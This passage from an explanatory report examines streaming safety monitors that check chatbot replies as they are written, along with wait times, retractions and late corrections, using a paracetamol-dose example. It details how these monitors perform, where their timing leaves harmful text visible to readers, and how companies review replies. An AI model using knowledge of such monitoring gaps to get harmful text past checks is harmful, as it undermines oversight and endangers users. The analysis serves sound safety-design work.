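| Checker | Harmful replies caught | Benign replies wrongly flagged | Macro F1 |
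|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, complete replies | 92.3% | 6.7% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, unfinished replies | 98.4% | 36.8% | 78.6% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, unfinished replies | 97.2% | 2.3% | 97.5% |

The ordinary classifier flagged more than a third of benign replies when given fragments. The monitor also beat the classifier that read complete replies, but this probably had more to do with that particular classifier than with the monitor. In a version with 1.5 billion parameters, reading the complete reply was slightly better (98.2% against 97.9%), so it is safer to conclude that the monitor roughly matched a full reading on this dataset.

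On average, it stopped a harmful reply after 18% of the text. It caught about half of the harmful replies within their first tenth and over 80% within the first 30%. For a 300-token reply, 18% is 54 tokens, which the paracetamol model would have written by about 1.6 seconds. Companies can adjust k. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. The researchers suggest a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people.

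The test and training replies came from the same collection and were labeled in the same way, so these scores may not hold for other kinds of harm. But other experiments confirm that fragments are harder to judge. In *ADTGuard* (2026), Meta's checker Llama Guard 4 lost 7 and 10 points of F1 on two test sets when it judged replies as they streamed.

Some newer checkers read the chat model's internal calculations instead of its text. The model has already done most of the processing of the reply, so the checker needs little extra computation. *PGuard* (2026) added less than 2.4% to the response time of a model with 122 billion parameters. However, these checkers need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't build one.

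### Detecting harm or forecasting it

Checkers for unfinished text also differ in what they predict. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, looks for the point where a reply becomes harmful. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it judges the user's prompt before the reply begins, then labels each new token safe, unsafe or controversial. In its training data, everything before the reply becomes harmful is labelled safe.

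In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a checker called StreamGuard to forecast how a reply will probably end. Their example is a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a checker that looks for the point where a reply turns harmful may let it through. But most of the likely continuations are harmful, so StreamGuard should give it a high score.

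To create training targets, the researchers cut replies off at many points and had four language models write four continuations each. A judge model then scored all 16 completed replies from 0 to 1. With M continuations, the target for a given point is the average score:

risk = (1/M) × (score₁ + score₂ + … + score_M)

If the judge gave 12 of the 16 continuations a score of 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening like "The" gets a low target even if the original reply turned out badly, because most replies that begin with "The" are fine. This sampling happens before deployment. In a live conversation, StreamGuard gives the text so far a single score. The checkers in the experiment took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, well under the 20 milliseconds the paracetamol model needs for a token.

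The main comparison tested StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 unsafe replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. Both checkers had 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard-Stream ran in its strict setting, which treats controversial text as unsafe. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the replies on time, against 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It caught 2.5% late, against 2.2%, and missed 4.9%, against 7.9%. On a separate set of harmless replies with alarming vocabulary, the false-alarm rates were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%. Across six standard test sets, StreamGuard's average F1 was 81.9%, against 80.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

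The gain is modest, as three percentage points of 813 replies is about 24 replies. The test doesn't show whether forecasting stops replies before the harm appears, which is its main attraction. Kavumba and colleagues counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence, so a stop before the first dangerous word in that sentence scored the same as one after the last. Because every reply in this test was unsafe, a checker that stopped everything would have scored 100%, and only the separate test on harmless replies would reveal that problem.

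Forecasting can also stop a reply that would have stayed harmless. If the forecast is accurate and the risk at some point is 0.75, a quarter of the replies that reach that point would have ended harmlessly. The company can't tell which ones, because the software stopped them before the model could finish. How readily the checker stops a reply depends partly on how the developers combine the 16 scores. When the researchers used the highest score instead of the average, the share of on-time stops rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on the harmless replies rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

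Forecasting suits omissions like the one in the paracetamol reply. Once the model has written the dose, a forecaster could estimate how likely the rest of the reply is to mention the cold remedy, and step in early if a mention is unlikely. StreamGuard can't do this because its judge model scored continuations for general safety. A company would need a judge that recognises missing medical warnings.

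### What the scores leave out

The scores for these checkers are based on replies, sentences and tokens, not on how much the user has read. At four words a second, a typical speed for silent reading, someone who starts at the top of the paracetamol reply will have read about 28 of its 225 words when a parallel one-second check finishes at 7.5 seconds. The whole reply is on the screen by then, and the user almost certainly hasn't reached the end but may well have read the dose.

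The position of the harm in a reply therefore matters as much as the speed of the checker. If a dangerous sentence starts 150 words in, the model writes it at about 4.5 seconds and the reader reaches it at about 38 seconds, so even a slow parallel check has time to remove it. If the dangerous sentence comes first, the reader starts reading it right away. The harm began in the first sentence in 91% of the 813 unsafe replies, and these are the cases where parallel checking protects the reader least. The proportion could be quite different for factual errors in ordinary conversations.

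Not everyone reads from the top, either. A user who wants to know how many tablets to take may jump straight to the number, and a programmer may copy a block of code without reading it. For careful readers, a company could gain time for the check by showing text more slowly than the model writes it. At eight words a second, twice the reading speed, only 56 words would be on the screen when the parallel check finished. The slower display would delay people who skim and could irritate other users.

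Scores are also hard to compare because studies define success differently. Yu and colleagues report that their sentence-level checker caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences across five test sets. On one of those sets, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught only 52.8% by that point, although it had stopped 89.9% on time in the StreamGuard experiment. The two experiments used different replies, and the two-sentence limit is counted from the start of the reply even if the harm begins much later.

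The sentence-level checker also wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies at some point before they ended. False alarms add up over the sentences of a reply, as they do over the turns of a conversation. The rate would probably be lower in everyday use, since safety test sets contain many borderline cases. But it doesn't measure how much the user loses when a safe reply is stopped, which could be a closing pleasantry or the second half of a set of first-aid instructions.

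### What the user sees when a reply stops or disappears

A reply can stop partway through unless the system holds all of it until the check is finished. If the system checks and releases the reply in chunks, the user sees only text that has passed the check. But if the third chunk fails, the first two stay on the screen and the answer breaks off, perhaps just before it gives precautions.

When a check fails in NVIDIA's software, the stream ends with a technical error such as "Blocked by self check output rails." One of NVIDIA's sample programs prints text as it arrives and has only a comment reminding the developer to handle this error. If the developer ignores the comment, the text stops, and the user may blame the connection or think the answer is complete. Li and colleagues point out that the software could also regenerate the reply or switch to another model.

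A retraction can be more confusing, because the user has seen text that is no longer there. The user may still remember the text, or have kept it in a screenshot or pasted it into a document.

Two chatbots made retraction widely known. In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose published a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. At one point a list of destructive acts, including hacking into computers, appeared on his screen, and then a message that the chatbot could not discuss the topic replaced it. In January 2025 users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reported that it did the same with political questions, such as whether people in China have a right to free speech. The app displayed detailed text and then replaced it with an apology and an offer to talk about maths, coding or logic.

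In both cases, people who had seen the text described it publicly, and reports covered the deletion as well. DeepSeek's users could also take the deletion as evidence of censorship, because they had seen that the model could answer and that something else had removed its answer. If the app had held the replies, the same users would have seen only a refusal. These incidents are a poor guide to how often retraction backfires, because people are more likely to report dramatic deletions than dull ones. The experiments on streaming checkers don't measure this either, since they replay or simulate replies and have no human readers.

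If the software retracted the paracetamol reply at 7.5 seconds and showed a standard refusal, the user might conclude that the chatbot isn't allowed to discuss medicines. Nothing on the screen would suggest that the dose was unsafe with the cold remedy, and a user who had already read "one or two tablets" could still take them.

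## How does waiting for a check affect the user?

Designers have long judged waiting times by three limits. A computer that responds within 0.1 seconds seems to react instantly. Within one second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought, and after about ten seconds their attention drifts. The limits go back to a 1968 paper by Robert Miller on conversations between people and computers, and the usability expert Jakob Nielsen popularised them in the 1990s. A writer for Web Performance Calendar doubted that much science lay behind such numbers, so he or she followed the citations in research on web speed and found that Miller's and Nielsen's works came up far more often than any others.

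By these limits, the 7.5-second wait when the whole paracetamol reply is held for a check would interrupt the user's thinking but just about keep their attention. However, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the limits may not apply to chatbots. Older research mostly dealt with predictable actions, such as opening a file. A chatbot's user doesn't know what the answer will be, and the exchange resembles a conversation, in which a pause can seem like thought or a fault. Users can also choose slower models because they expect better answers.

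### Longer waits in text

In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, 240 adults in the United States who regularly used AI assistants each completed three short writing tasks with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half had creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan for an online school platform. The others had advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wants to leave marketing and become an artist. The wait for the first token was 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and it stayed the same for each participant throughout. While waiting, participants saw a pulsing cursor but no message. The text then streamed at 25 tokens a second for everyone.

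The length of the wait made no significant difference to what people did. They sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks, so someone in the 20-second group spent just under two minutes of a 25-minute session waiting. People copied text, edited prompts and restarted chats at similar rates after short and long waits. Ratings of effort and frustration didn't differ significantly either.

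The wait affected how people rated the replies. On a scale from 1 to 7, thoughtfulness was 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness was 6.19 after two seconds and 6.44 after nine. These differences are small, about 0.3 standard deviations. The study itself reports effect size as partial eta squared, which was 0.037 for thoughtfulness and 0.032 for usefulness. This means the wait accounted for 3% to 4% of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside what the other factors explain.

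Even these small effects are uncertain. Five of the experiment's seven ratings of the replies, including trust and clarity, didn't change significantly with the wait. With seven tests, one may look significant by chance, and a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.007. Thoughtfulness (0.007) is borderline, and usefulness (0.028) is clearly above that threshold. Tan and colleagues also say usefulness peaked at nine seconds, but their published averages imply a rating of about 6.4 after both nine and 20 seconds. The data fit a slight penalty for very fast replies better than an ideal wait of nine seconds.

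About 27% of participants noticed a delay when the wait was two seconds, 66% when it was nine and 82% when it was 20. Nearly one in five people who waited 20 seconds for every reply therefore said they hadn't noticed a delay. The 140 who had noticed one explained how it affected them:

- 45% said it made little or no difference.
- 31% thought the AI was using the time to think or process their request.
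- 14% accepted the wait as long as the answer was good.
- 14% suspected a technical problem, and one wondered "if my internet cut off".
- 7% described frustration, anxiety or distraction, and such comments became more common as the waits grew.

Twelve participants said they had changed how they worked, for example by putting more into each prompt. Seven of them were in the 20-second group. Participants had no deadline and nothing at stake, so people with urgent questions may well be less patient.

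### Longer waits in speech

Waiting did much more damage in an experiment with spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people at a university wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to nine characters, including a shop manager, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model wrote the characters' replies, and a speech program read them aloud.

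Each character began to answer 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the participant finished speaking. During the delay, some characters only looked at the participant, some had a rotating icon above their heads and a processing sound, and some made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Each participant talked to nine characters, one for each combination of delay and filler, and rated each character after a conversation designed to last at least five turns.

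Without a filler, participants rated characters that took 6.5 seconds to respond significantly worse on every measure than those that took 1.5 seconds. They found the slower characters less engaging and less competent, felt more uncomfortable, and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest delay as their least favourite. Random choices would average 18 in each case.

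The table gives partial eta squared for each rating. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Rating | Effect of delay | Effect of filler type |
|---|---|---|
| Character was quick to respond | 0.422* | 0.081* |
| Engagement | 0.107* | 0.022* |
| Good impression | 0.127* | 0.023* |
| Discomfort | 0.021* | 0.006 |
| Competence | 0.065* | 0.017* |
| Willingness to interact again | 0.074* | 0.011 |

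Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds significantly degrade the experience. But they tested only three delays, too few to locate a threshold that precisely. Without fillers, increasing the delay from 1.5 to 4 seconds significantly worsened only the rating for speed, and increasing it from 4 to 6.5 seconds significantly worsened only the ratings for speed and engagement. A gradual decline would fit these results as well as a sudden drop after four seconds.

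### What fillers and progress messages can repair

The thinking gesture and spoken phrase made the characters seem quicker to respond at the two longer delays, but didn't significantly improve any other rating at any given delay. The icon and sound brought no significant improvement, and two participants thought the icon signalled an error. The analysis may have missed small benefits because it applied a strict correction for 36 comparisons. Based on the table's right-hand column, the choice of filler appears to have had some overall influence on engagement, impression and competence, but much less than the delay did. Participants still liked the idea of fillers, and 35 of the 54 ranked the gesture and phrase first for future applications.

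In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) tested gestures and phrases separately. Their 18 participants talked to a virtual character in a café, with delays of about two seconds. On a five-point scale of how alive the character seemed, gestures scored 4.22, no feedback 3.67, random phrases such as "Hmm" 3.44 and a loading spinner 3.39. Gestures scored significantly higher than the phrases and the spinner, but not significantly higher than no feedback. Arora and colleagues conclude that a spinner makes a character seem less human, but they showed only that it does worse than a gesture. A spinner is also more natural in a chat window than above a virtual character's head.

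A filler phrase can shorten the silence without making the answer arrive sooner. *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (2026) reports a field test in which a public robot began with a fixed phrase such as "yeah" or "I see", and the average wait for the first sound fell from 2.45 to 0.94 seconds. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) presents a system in which a fast model speaks filler phrases while a slower one prepares the answer. The fillers came within about a second, while the slower model took 2.9 to 7.2 seconds on average, depending on the task. Users rated this system faster but less natural than a leading model, and were equally satisfied with both.

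Fixed phrases have an advantage as filler during a safety check because the company can approve them beforehand, whereas filler that a model generates on the spot is itself unchecked. But even an approved phrase can mislead the user if the reply fails the check. For example, a user who asks for something dangerous might hear "yeah" and then a refusal.

In text, the words shown during a wait can have a considerable effect. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe a bad habit and a difficult feeling to a chatbot. Two groups saw a panel with the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the advice appeared. The panel stressed empathy for one group and expertise for the other. A third group saw no panel.

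Compared with no panel, the empathy panel raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6 out of 100, and the expertise panel raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. The same prompt produced the advice for all three groups. The group without a panel also had no five-second pause, so part of the benefit could come from the pause. But both panels lasted equally long, and the empathy panel scored about ten points higher than the expertise panel for emotional responsiveness, so that difference must come from the words. A few participants disliked the panels, including one who was "irritated because it took too long".

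### Why the results for text and speech differ

The length of the delay can't explain why waiting helped slightly in Tan's experiment but hurt in Maslych's, because the wait that helped was longer. Ratings were better after nine seconds than after two in Tan's experiment, which used text, but worse after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5 in Maslych's, which used speech.

The task may explain part of it. People who are writing can use a pause, and five of Tan's participants said they had, for example to plan their next prompt. Participants in virtual reality had little to do except look at a character who wasn't answering. When they explained why they liked a particular character least, 20 of the 54 mentioned its lack of motion during the wait. But Tan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of waiting differed between creation and advice tasks, so modest differences between tasks don't seem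 to matter much.

The two experiments also measured different things. Tan's participants rated the replies, while Maslych's mostly rated the character and the experience of talking to it. A person can find an answer well considered and still dislike waiting for it, so the findings may conflict less than they seem to.

Expectations are another likely cause. Each of Tan's participants experienced only one speed and could compare it only with chatbots they had used before. Maslych's participants experienced three speeds, and a 6.5-second wait seems longer to someone who has just had an answer in 1.5 seconds. Testing the same people in every condition also lets the analysis remove stable differences between them, which tends to make partial eta squared larger, so the 0.107 for engagement in speech and the 0.037 for thoughtfulness in text are not directly comparable.

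Neither experiment compared text with speech, so they can't show how much the medium contributes. Measuring this would require a study in which people do the same task with the same delays, some by typing and some by talking.

### Why speech leaves less room for a check

Users are probably less patient with delays in speech. Arora and colleagues cite research that found an average gap of about 0.24 seconds between speakers in English conversation, and listeners may take a longer gap as hesitation or confusion. Maslych and colleagues cite findings that a silence of more than four seconds can signal a breakdown in communication, and that a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds can come across as a negative answer. If a chatbot goes silent for that long during a check, a user who has asked aloud whether two medicines are safe together could take the silence as a "no".

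Voice systems have trouble with timing even without a check. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can listen and speak at the same time. The four commercial models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba, started a proper reply within the required interval 27.5% to 41.3% of the time. Averaged over all 14 models, the success rate was 60.9% when the conversation called for a delayed reply and 8.0% when it called for an immediate one.

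Errors are also harder to undo in speech. A chat window can remove a sentence before a slow reader reaches it, but a voice system cannot take back words the user has heard. It can only stop talking and add a spoken correction. The user can interrupt, but in the tests by Dong and colleagues, the four commercial models took an average of 1.6 to 2.4 seconds to stop talking. At 150 words a minute, a normal speaking pace, the user would hear another four to six words in that time.

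The slow pace of speech does give the checker some time. The paracetamol reply would take 90 seconds to read aloud, but the model writes it in 6.5. A system that writes text before turning it into speech could quickly check a harmless 15-word opening sentence and start playing it. That sentence lasts six seconds, long enough for the model to write nearly all the rest and for the checker to start reading it. The user would notice only the short delay at the start. This doesn't work if the dose is in the opening sentence, and it may not work for models that produce speech directly.

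### Delays that affect only some turns

None of these experiments tested a delay caused by a safety check. Tan's participants had the same wait for every reply, and each of Maslych's characters had one fixed delay. No published study appears to have tested a check that delays only some turns of a conversation, although companies already use such checks.

OpenAI introduced a notice for some requests about biology or cybersecurity: "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." The user could wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company offered this option because its safeguards can inconvenience harmless users. OpenAI's current help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, covers ChatGPT and the company's coding and developer products. It says the notice doesn't in itself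 mean the user has broken a rule, but gives no typical length for the delay.

When the notice was introduced, an account with many flagged requests could temporarily have every request checked, whatever the subject. The safeguard could therefore cause occasional delays for most users and steady delays for someone like a biologist or a security researcher. Tan's results are more relevant to the steady delays, though her participants had no reason to think they were under suspicion.

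An occasional delay barely changes a company's average response time. If a check adds seven seconds to 5% of turns, the average wait rises by only 0.35 seconds, but users on the affected turns wait the full seven seconds longer. Nielsen, quoted in the University of Chicago course notes *Week 4*, advises that feedback matters most when response times vary a lot, because users then don't know what to expect. Tan and colleagues cite research suggesting that once people are used to a system's speed, an unexpectedly slow response can reduce their confidence in it.

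These findings suggest that users would mind an occasional check more than the steady waits in Tan's experiment. However, people who use reasoning models are used to waits that vary with the question, so an extra pause might not stand out unless the question is easy. A nurse who gets an instant answer about tax law and then waits eight seconds for one about a standard dose may well conclude that the subject caused the delay. An experiment could test this by delaying a few randomly chosen turns and recording whether users wait, rephrase the question or leave.

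### When a check looks like thinking

Some users aren't told that a check is running. In its developer guide, OpenAI says it may delay streamed replies to a user who might be violating its policies while it runs additional checks, and suggests that developers add a loading spinner. Judging by the comments in Tan's experiment, some people who see that spinner will assume the model is thinking hard about their question.

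Whether the wait misleads users depends on what the check covers. Tan and colleagues argue that delays from genuine computation may need little justification, while companies that slow replies down to influence users should be open about it or give users control. A safety check is genuine computation and isn't meant to influence users, but they may still misunderstand its purpose. For example, a filter for violence and self-harm would pass the faulty paracetamol reply. The delay might make that reply seem more carefully considered, although it would be no more accurate.

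The harm from a silent pause is probably small for most users. In Tan's experiment, a pause raised thoughtfulness by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust. However, *Hear You in Silence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted and followed an algorithm's accurate advice more when the algorithm responded slowly. If slowness has the same effect when the advice is wrong, a pause could make a user more likely to take the eight tablets.

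The risk is greater when words accompany the pause. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, a few sentences about expertise raised the score for understanding and trust by ten points, although the prompt behind the advice was the same. A "Thinking" label or a spoken "let me think" is false if the model has finished writing and only the checker is still working. A plain spinner avoids this problem. OpenAI's notice about safety checks is more informative, but a vaguer label such as "Checking this answer" could increase the risk, because users would reasonably take it to mean that something had checked the dose.

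## What happens when a correction arrives after the user has read the answer?

Some checks take longer than users will wait. A program may have to look up every medicine mentioned in a conversation, or an employee may not read the exchange until the evening. The company can deliver the answer first and correct it later, but by then the user has read at least part of it and may have acted on it. The wrong answer is also in the conversation history, so it is part of the model's input for each new reply.

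### Three ways to deliver the correction

The software can replace the old message with a corrected one, so anyone who rereads the conversation will find only the right advice. But someone who has already read the old version has no reason to look at it again, and if they do, the text won't match what they remember.

A correction can also appear as a notice attached to the old message. The original stays readable, and users can tell what the notice refers to because it sits beside the words it corrects. Like a replacement, though, it works only if that part of the conversation is on the screen.

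A follow-up correction appears as a new turn, where the user is already looking. But it may be far from the error, so it has to identify the statement it corrects. It also interrupts whatever the user is doing.

The table shows how the three methods would work in the paracetamol example after different delays.

| Method | 5 seconds after the reply | After two more turns | The next day |
|---|---|---|---|
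| Replace the message | The text changes while the user is reading | The message has probably scrolled out of view | Only someone who rereads the chat sees the new text |
| Attach a notice | The user sees it if it is close to the dose | Out of view, unless the software links to it | Only someone who rereads the chat sees it, but it shows that the advice changed |
| Send a new turn | It appears below a reply the user is still reading | The user sees it, but it follows an answer about something else | The user sees it on opening the chat, or through a notification |

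A company can combine the methods, for example by sending a new turn for the user who is there now and attaching a notice for anyone who scrolls back.

### Five seconds later

Suppose the correction to the paracetamol reply is ready 11.5 seconds after the user asks the question, five seconds after the model finishes replying. Someone who reads four words a second has read about 44 of the 225 words by then. They have probably seen the dose, but hardly anyone could have swallowed a tablet yet. A correction at this point protects the user almost as well as holding the reply would have, provided the user notices it.

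Users might not notice a correction in time if it appears as a new turn below the reply. Reading the whole reply takes about 57 seconds, and someone who only wanted the dose may stop long before the end. A notice directly under the dose is more likely to work. If the software rewrites the message instead, it may put the warning in a paragraph the user has already read, and the rest of the text will shift while they are reading it. Highlighting the new sentence would help them notice the warning, but the text would still shift.

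### After two more turns

In the next version of the example, the user asks whether coffee helps a headache, the chatbot answers, and then the correction arrives. A few minutes have passed, which is long enough to take two tablets. "Check the label before you take any" now comes too late for some users, so the correction has to work both for people who have taken the tablets and for people who haven't. The chatbot also has to specify which answer it is correcting, because the user would take "My last answer was wrong" to mean the answer about coffee.

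The user may be typing when the correction appears. Suppose they write "Great, I'll take two more at bedtime" and press send half a second after the correction arrives. In the conversation history, their message follows the correction, so the model may treat it as a response from someone who has read the warning and decided to ignore it. Similarly, "OK, thanks" would look like an acknowledgement of the warning. The software could prevent this by recording when the user started typing and telling the model that they probably hadn't seen the correction. It could also hold the correction until the user sends the message and put it at the start of the next reply. But the user might put the phone down and take the tablets without sending anything, so holding back a correction is risky if the error is dangerous.

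This problem is worse in spoken conversation, because nobody can talk while the correction plays. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that joins group meetings on Zoom and corrects the people in them. It checks what people say against a document it receives before the meeting. When it detects an error, it usually gives the speakers a chance to correct themselves, and speaks only after the error has come up a set number of times without a correction (two by default).

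The researchers tested Jarvis on simulated conversations with planted errors. When the speakers corrected an error themselves, Jarvis stayed silent afterwards in 97% of cases. Without the waiting period and the check for self-correction, it spoke too early in 80% of cases, before the speakers had corrected themselves. Waiting also caused Jarvis to miss some errors. It responded to only 77% of the errors that nobody corrected, and in 44 of the 166 cases it missed, it had waited for one more turn and never returned to the error.

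Jarvis waits for two seconds of silence before speaking a correction, and if a newer correction is ready by then, it drops the older one. If someone interrupts within the first two seconds of the correction, Jarvis repeats the whole correction later. If the interruption comes between two and five seconds in, it resumes from the sentence it was speaking, and after five seconds it drops the rest. A chat program could use similar rules, with a pause in typing instead of silence.

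Oh and colleagues then tried Jarvis with 23 participants in 14 meetings about a research paper. During the meetings, a member of the research team made deliberate mistakes. Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times, and 85% of these decisions came within two turns of the problem. Its facts were right in 148 cases, partly right in 15 and wrong in one. In some parts of the meeting, Jarvis had to raise a virtual hand and wait for permission to speak. The median wait was 6.5 seconds, but one in ten lasted more than 50 seconds and the longest lasted 133 seconds.

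Some corrections were out of date by the time Jarvis could deliver them. In ten cases, a participant had already stated the right fact. In another case, the group had moved on from a device's technology to a survey of its users by the time Jarvis got permission to speak. Jarvis doesn't track changes of topic, so it still explained the device's streaming protocols, but it began with "About streaming protocols", so listeners could tell what it was referring to.

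More participants still preferred Jarvis to raise its hand before speaking (ten) than to speak directly (five), while eight said it depended. On a five-point scale where a higher score means less intrusive, they gave direct speech 3.57 and the raised hand 4.70. Showing the relevant page of the document had a larger effect, raising trust in the answers from 2.48 to 4.74. Everyone tried the settings in the same order, so part of these gains may come from getting used to Jarvis.

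One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly. Embarrassment should matter less when a chatbot corrects its own mistake. A written correction is also easier to skim or ignore than a spoken one, so a chatbot can speak up sooner than Jarvis does. It also gains little by waiting for the user to find the error. The people in the meetings could have noticed a mistake because they had read the paper, but the paracetamol user asked because they didn't know the answer.

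### The next day

If the user takes two tablets straight away and two more every four hours, they reach the daily maximum of eight after 12 hours. A correction within two hours would come after one dose, but by the next day they would have taken all four. It would then be too late to tell them to check the label first, so the company needs to find out how much they have taken and, if it is over the limit, send them to a doctor or pharmacist.

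The user has probably closed the chat by then. They won't see a correction added to it until they reopen it, so the company has to alert them by notification, email or phone. If the user has started another conversation, it may not include the old history, so a correction posted there has to explain what the original question was.

In a trial of Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, researchers at Dartmouth College contacted users after they had read the chatbot's answers. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks of treatment, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

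In the Therabot trial, trained staff supervised all of the chatbot's replies "post-transmission", meaning after they had been sent, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an academic's summary of the trial paper. If a reply was inappropriate, staff contacted the participant to correct it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions only that the researchers evaluated conversations, which leaves unclear whether they read the replies before or after participants did.

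In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About 100 people used the chatbot, Therabot, and sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. If each message got one reply, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. The true error rate could be higher, since reviewers can miss errors.

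Participants were fairly satisfied with Therabot, rating it 5.30 out of 7 overall, 6.42 for ease of use and 4.90 for similarity to a real therapist. But at most 13 of the 100 or so users received a correction, so these ratings can't show how people feel about being corrected. They do suggest that most people can still like a service that sends a few late corrections.

Few projects supervise replies this closely. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that human oversight was limited and systematic monitoring of harmful events was sparse. Where staff read conversations, the delay varies widely. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (2025), staff checked for alarming replies two or three times a week, so a harmful reply could have gone uncorrected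 for days. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and concluded that none of these participants needed to be contacted. On the paracetamol schedule, a user corrected after two hours would have taken one dose instead of four.

### What happens to the wrong answer in the history

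If the software attaches a correction to the old message on the user's screen but leaves the conversation history unchanged, the model's input won't include it. For example, if the old message wrongly said to wait four hours between doses, the model may well repeat that interval when the user asks about the next dose.

The company can change the history in several ways:

- **Delete the wrong reply.** The user then remembers something that the model has no record of. If they write "but you said two tablets", the model may deny it, or apologise for a statement it cannot find.
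- **Rewrite the reply.** The model then has a record of a warning it never gave. It may write "as I mentioned, your cold remedy may contain paracetamol" to someone who was told no such thing.
- **Keep the reply and add the correction as a later turn.** The history then matches what the user experienced. It also avoids the extra computation that editing an early turn causes. But the model still reads the wrong answer every time it writes a reply.

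Keeping both seems the safest of the three, as long as the correction states clearly which advice no longer applies. However, other turns may contain the same error. If the chatbot's answer about coffee included "have a cup with your two tablets", correcting the earlier reply would leave that sentence unchanged.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, studied how to find the faulty turn in a conversation. In their experiments, an assistant misunderstands something while trying to work out what the user wants. For example, the user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.". Several turns later it suggests a flight and the user rejects it, which shows that something went wrong but not in which turn.

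Their method, Loci, starts with a list of everything the user might want. Each turn acts as a rule that excludes some of the options. If the user really wanted an option that turn 2 excluded, then the assistant must have misunderstood turn 2. Loci therefore estimates how likely each remaining option is and adds up the probabilities of the options that a turn excluded:

cᵢ = sum of b(x) over all options x that turn i excluded

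Here b(x) is the estimated probability that the user wants option x, and cᵢ is the probability that the assistant misunderstood turn i. Loci calculates b(x) by giving each option a weight, which is the product of one factor per turn. If a turn allows the option, the factor is ρ, the assumed reliability of a turn. If the turn excludes it, the factor is (1 − ρ) × q, where q reflects how likely a misunderstanding was to produce that particular rule. If all options were equally likely at the start, dividing each option's weight by the total gives b(x).

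Suppose the user has stated three requirements and rejected one flight, and four other flights are possible. Turn 2 alone excluded two of them, turn 1 alone excluded the third, and turns 1 and 3 both excluded the fourth. With ρ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, q = 1, each of the first three flights has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The fourth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The total is 0.252, so the scores are

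- turn 1: (0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 = 0.36
- turn 2: (0.081 + 0.081) / 0.252 = 0.64
- turn 3: 0.009 / 0.252 = 0.04

Turn 2 is probably the source of the problem, but the evidence is not overwhelming. Loci then compares the highest score with two thresholds. If the score is above the upper threshold, the software removes what the assistant recorded at that turn. If it is between the two, the assistant asks the user to confirm the requirement. If it is below the lower threshold, the assistant keeps everything and continues.

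Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a guessing game similar to Twenty Questions, with errors they had inserted. When each turn had a 50% chance of being misunderstood, the turn Loci rated most suspect was faulty 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the next best method. They then had language models play the game in free conversation, where misunderstandings arose naturally. The table shows how many more exchanges the assistant needed on average to reach the right answer after its first failure.

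| What the assistant did after a failure | Further exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| Started the conversation again | 41.8 |
| Asked about the most recent turns first | 20.2 |
| Asked about every turn that Loci suspected | 12.0 |
| Removed every turn that Loci suspected | 11.1 |
| Removed, asked or kept, depending on the score | 8.1 |

The model was also poor at finding its own mistakes. Recovery took 41% fewer exchanges with Loci's ranking of the suspect turns than with the model's own. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so a current one might do better.

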